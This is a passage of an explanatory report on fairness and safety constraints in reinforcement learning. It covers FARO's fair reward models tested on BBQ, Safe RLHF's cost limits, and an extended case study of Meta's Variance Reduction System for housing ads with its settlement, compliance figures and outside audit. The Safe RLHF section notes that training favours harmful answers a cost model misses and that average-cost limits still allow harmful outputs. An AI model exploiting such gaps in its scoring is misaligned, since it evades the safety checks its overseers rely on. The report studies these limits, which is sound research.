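|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward: score difference | 0.5 | 1.5 | |
| Ordinary reward: predicted preference | 62% | 82% | 20 points |
| Ordinary reward: tuned model gives preferred answer | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Fair reward: score difference | 1 | 1 | |
| Fair reward: predicted preference | 73% | 73% | 0 points |
| Fair reward: tuned model gives preferred answer | 73% | 40% | 33 points |

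The ordinary reward happened to favour the group that the starting model served badly. The fair reward treats both groups alike, so it leaves the starting model's difference between them in place.

Choi and colleagues trained reward models for three small language models on PRISM, a collection of preferences that records people's backgrounds. They then used a test called BBQ. Its ambiguous questions do not contain enough information to answer, so choosing a person instead of "unknown" can reveal a stereotype. The table shows the bias score on these questions (lower is better).

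| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Permitted attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Accuracy changed little in most cases. For Gemma with demographic parity, it fell from 63.9% to 63.2% on the ambiguous questions. The results are encouraging, but the reward model produced the BBQ scores by picking among the multiple-choice options, so they do not test whether fairness carries over to a tuned language model. The comparison is also with the original language model, not an unconstrained reward model trained on PRISM, so some of the improvement could come from the preference data.

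A smaller test on US census employment data does include an unconstrained model. The demographic-parity constraint cut the average gap there from 3.7 points to 0.7, and accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.9%.

FARO is still reward engineering. The designer sets a limit instead of a fairness weight, and anyone with the data can check whether the reward model meets it. But the limit applies to the reward model, and ordinary training then maximises the reward with no fairness limit on the language model's answers. A developer who wants a language model to treat groups alike has to measure and limit the gap between groups in what the model writes.

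### Bad answers behind a good average

Even when a constraint applies to the answers, a limit on the expected cost allows some harmful answers. In the three-answer example, the policy that meets the limit still gives harmful instructions 22% of the time. A very safe answer can offset several harmful ones. One answer with a cost of −10 and five with a cost of 2 average zero, although the five are probably harmful. A stricter limit reduces the problem, but how strict it should be depends on how the costs are distributed.

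Safe RLHF offers no guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the approach of Thomas and colleagues to provide one. Chittepu and colleagues point out that an expected cost can also miss rare but severe failures, which has led to methods that constrain the whole distribution of costs.

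Pandit and colleagues concede that their hinge penalty also limits only the average cost, and argue that training against the worst possible answer would be brittle. Instead, they check individual answers after training. They generate ten answers per prompt and apply the penalty to each one's cost. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the selected answers safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF. This check works only if at least one of the ten answers is safe and the cost model scores it as safe.

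Cost models make mistakes, and training favours the harmful answers they overlook. Of 898 answers that Pandit and colleagues' model wrote and their cost model passed as safe, human experts judged 56 to be unsafe. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, propose training against the worst case in a set of plausible scoring functions, so that one mistaken score does less damage. The designer has to decide how wrong the scores might be, and a set that is too small gives no protection. In their language-model experiment, they used Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million parameters, and checked whether training converged, not whether the answers became safer.

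## What happened when Meta's ad delivery was held to a fairness limit?

In January 2023, Meta began using reinforcement learning to influence which Americans saw housing ads on Facebook and Instagram. A legal settlement required the company to bring the mix of people who saw each ad closer to the mix who could have seen it. Meta met the agreed limits, but an outside audit found that the system also made it more expensive to reach people.

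The US government sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act. An advertiser chooses a target audience, and Meta's algorithms then choose which members of it see the ad. The government alleged that both steps discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a *Variance Reduction System* (VRS) to correct disparities by sex and estimated race or ethnicity in the second step, ad delivery. Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum.

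### What the agreement limits

The agreement compares two sets of shares for each ad. A group's *delivery ratio*, $d_g$, is its share of the ad's impressions, meaning the times Meta displayed the ad. Its *eligible ratio*, $e_g$, is its share of all impressions, for ads of any kind, that the ad's target audience received in the previous 30 days. Someone who saw 300 ads in that time therefore counts three times as much as someone who saw 100. The gap between the two, which Meta calls the *variance*, is

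$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_g \left| e_g - d_g \right|$$

The gap is the share of impressions that would have to move between groups for each group's share to match its eligible ratio. If women have an eligible ratio of 50% and receive 40% of an ad's impressions, the gap is 10 percentage points.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), Meta's technical paper on the system, relates this measure to the two main definitions of group fairness. A gap of zero resembles equal opportunity if matching the advertiser's criteria counts as being qualified for the ad, and demographic parity if the criteria only roughly describe who might be interested.

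The agreement requires only a set share of ads to stay within a limit. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that, by the end of that year, the gap had to be at most 10 points for 91.7% of housing ads when measured by sex and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity, counting only ads with more than 1,000 impressions. There are separate levels for a 5-point gap and for all ads with at least 300 impressions.

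### How the controller changes who sees an ad

Whenever Meta has space to show someone an ad, it holds an auction. Each ad's total is the advertiser's bid plus a score for the quality of the user's experience, and the highest total wins. The VRS multiplies a housing ad's bid before the auction. For example, a housing ad with a bid of 4 and a quality score of 2 has a total of 6. If the best competing ad has a total of 8, a multiplier of 1.5 raises the housing ad's total to 8 as well.

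A neural network, the *controller*, decides whether to raise the bid. It receives a summary of the user's activity and the sign of the ad's current gap for each group, which shows whether the group has received too few impressions or too many. It does not receive the user's sex or race. Meta takes sex from people's profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes, but from this data it gives the controller only the signs, which it calculates from group totals, with random noise added to protect privacy.

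The controller's training reward covers a batch of impressions. If $v_g$ is group *g*'s delivery ratio minus its eligible ratio at the start of the batch, and $n_g$ is the number of new impressions the group receives, the reward is

$$-\sum_g \mathrm{sign}(v_g)\, n_g$$

Suppose an ad has reached too few women, and the next batch of ten impressions goes to six women and four men. The reward is 6 − 4 = 2.

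Meta trained the controller offline by rerunning logged auctions in a simulator with random bid adjustments. The network scores each user, and training adjusts it until the scores in a batch add up to the batch's reward. If the ad has reached too few women, a user who is a woman with probability 0.8 adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the reward on average. The network learns to guess from people's activity who belongs to the group that needs more impressions, although it is never given any individual's group.

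This is a very simple kind of reinforcement learning. Timmaraju and colleagues assume that a bid adjustment does not affect which users or gaps the controller encounters later in the batch, so the controller can choose the best immediate action each time, without the long-term planning that makes lending difficult.

Meta also trained one controller for sex and another for race, and gave each an equal vote. A bid goes up only if both vote to raise it. This avoided combining sex and race into one reward, which usually takes trial and error, according to Timmaraju and colleagues.

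In one version of the system, the bid rises only when the gender and race controllers both signal an increase, and otherwise it falls. For example, an ad may have reached too few women and too few Black people. If the controllers guess everyone's groups correctly, the bid rises for Black women but falls for Black men, white women and white men, even though Black men and white women each belong to a group that needs more impressions.

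In a two-week test on Meta's live system, Timmaraju and colleagues compared this version with one that only raises bids. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of housing ads with a gap above 10 points.

| Version | By sex | By estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 54% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 76% | 54% |

If 20% of ads had been over the limit by sex, for example, the second version would have left about 5% over it. Both versions did better in simulation, where the second had reductions of 92% and 68%. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to the demands of running the system live and to imperfections in the simulator. They don't report results for advertisers' costs or the number of people reached.

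### The limit is outside the training objective

The 10-point limit is in the agreement but not in the controller's reward. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023), a post for general readers, describes the system's "explicit goal" as minimising the gap, so nothing in the reward makes the controller stop at 10 points. The controller receives only the sign of the gap, so it treats an ad that is 1 point off the same as one that is 30 points off.

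The strength of each correction is also fixed. To raise bids, Meta looked at past auctions and chose a multiplier that would put a housing ad at the top about 40% of the time. To lower bids, it chose one that would put the ad at the bottom about 85% of the time. Meta set these numbers by hand, much like fixed penalty weights, although it could base them on auction data.

The VRS is therefore not a constrained method in the sense of the earlier sections, because its training does not maximise revenue subject to a fairness limit or adjust a multiplier until the limit holds. Instead, people enforced the limit. Every four months, Meta had to report the gaps to an outside reviewer. If it missed the agreed levels, it had to explain why and describe its remedy. After two failures in a row, the dispute could go to court.

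### Who checked the results

The reviewer was the consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent. The required levels rose in stages. The first stage required 82.6% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions to be within 10 points by sex and 72.2% by race. Guidehouse confirmed that Meta reached 89.7% and 77.2%. The table shows the final levels and the results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

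| | At least 300 impressions: required | Achieved | More than 1,000 impressions: required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, gap of at most 10 points | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5 points | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10 points | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5 points | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but the firm recalculated the gaps from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, so it could catch an error in the arithmetic more easily than an error in the totals. Guidehouse also tested Meta's measurement process on artificial data. It found that the results were sensitive to the probability threshold Meta uses to assign someone to a racial group, but considered Meta's choice of 50% reasonable.

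### An audit with paired ads

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system without Meta's help. The researchers bought each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which activates the VRS, and once without the label. Advertisers have to label real housing ads, so the researchers used six non-housing ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They ran each one on three audiences to measure differences by sex and three to measure differences by race, for a total of 36 pairs. Each ad ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

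Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads. Imana and colleagues therefore built audiences from North Carolina voter records, taking Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others. They could then infer a person's likely race from where the ad was shown.

Without the VRS, the gap by race was above 10 points in all 18 pairs. With it, the gap was below 10 points in all 18 and below 5 in 15 of them. The gap by sex was already below 5 points in 15 of 18 pairs without the VRS, so there was much less to correct.

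But ads with the VRS also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. These effects may come partly from corrections that the limit did not require, since the controller also acts on ads with small gaps. The voting rule may also contribute, because it can lower the bid for most users.

The audit has several weaknesses. Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratios, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that used the VRS. Those ads are bound to be close to a baseline calculated from their own results. This is less worrying because an independent check gave a similar figure. The estimated baseline was 42% Black, and about 43% of the people Meta could match to accounts were Black. The two ads in each pair also went to different audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other, but they may then have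 faced different competition from other advertisers. The size of the cost was estimated from small, one-day campaigns for products other than housing, which may not be typical.

Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to US employment and credit ads in October 2023, but the audit suggests it worked less well there. When the hair ad carried a housing label, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. With an employment or credit label, 55–60% did, close to the 60–65% without the VRS, and the gap stayed above 10 points. Only housing ads had legally binding levels. This comparison used one ad on three audiences, so it is suggestive at best.

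Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most of the 36 comparisons, this reached more people in each group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions. Meta would also have to split the budgets itself, because it bars housing advertisers from targeting by sex. Still, the result suggests that much of the extra cost comes from the design of the VRS rather than the fairness limit.

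### Meeting the limit without reaching more people

Meta can also meet a limit on shares by levelling down. Suppose an ad's eligible audience is half women, and the ad receives 700 impressions from men and 300 from women, a gap of 20 points. Cutting the men's impressions to 450 reduces the gap to 10 points without showing the ad to any more women. Writing for Upturn, a US non-profit that works on technology and justice, Ebadolahi (2025) criticises the settlement for allowing this in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*. Her analysis draws on the audit, so it is not separate evidence. In four of the audit's six pairs for the hair ad, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups.

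The limit also counts impressions instead of people. If 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the impressions are split equally and the gap by sex is zero.

Another weakness is that large and small ads count equally towards the required percentages. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads studied by Imana and colleagues, the requirement for race would let a company exempt the largest 19%, which account for 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but the published percentages are not enough to rule it out. Ebadolahi adds that the VRS does not cover other protected characteristics, such as disability and national origin, or discrimination against combinations of groups.

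Most of these problems have straightforward remedies. An agreement could measure the number of people reached, set separate levels for large and small ads, and forbid a fall in total impressions. Each would add a constraint, and the cost to advertisers would depend on how Meta chose to meet them all.

Meta publicly defends the system on the basis of its compliance. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), writing as Meta's vice president of civil rights, cites the reviewer's findings and the system's extension beyond housing. In its post for general readers, Meta concedes that no system is likely to achieve several fairness goals perfectly, that measurements arrive late, and that ads with few impressions leave little opportunity for correction. Neither post gives a figure for the cost to advertisers.

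### After the agreement expired

The agreement and the court order behind it were due to end after four years, on 27 June 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, showed no filings after January 2023, so nobody had ended the case early by then. No extension appears to have been announced since, which suggests that court oversight ended on schedule.

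It is unclear whether Meta still runs the VRS, since the company does not appear to have announced either keeping it or switching it off. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer's reports on the system's performance, none of which covers ads after August 2024.

If the order has expired, Meta no longer has to meet the agreed percentages or pay for a reviewer, but it must still follow the Fair Housing Act. The government's promise not to sue over the same allegations lasted only as long as the agreement, so the government could bring a new case about later conduct. A new case seems unlikely while federal agencies are under orders to give disparate-impact cases low priority.
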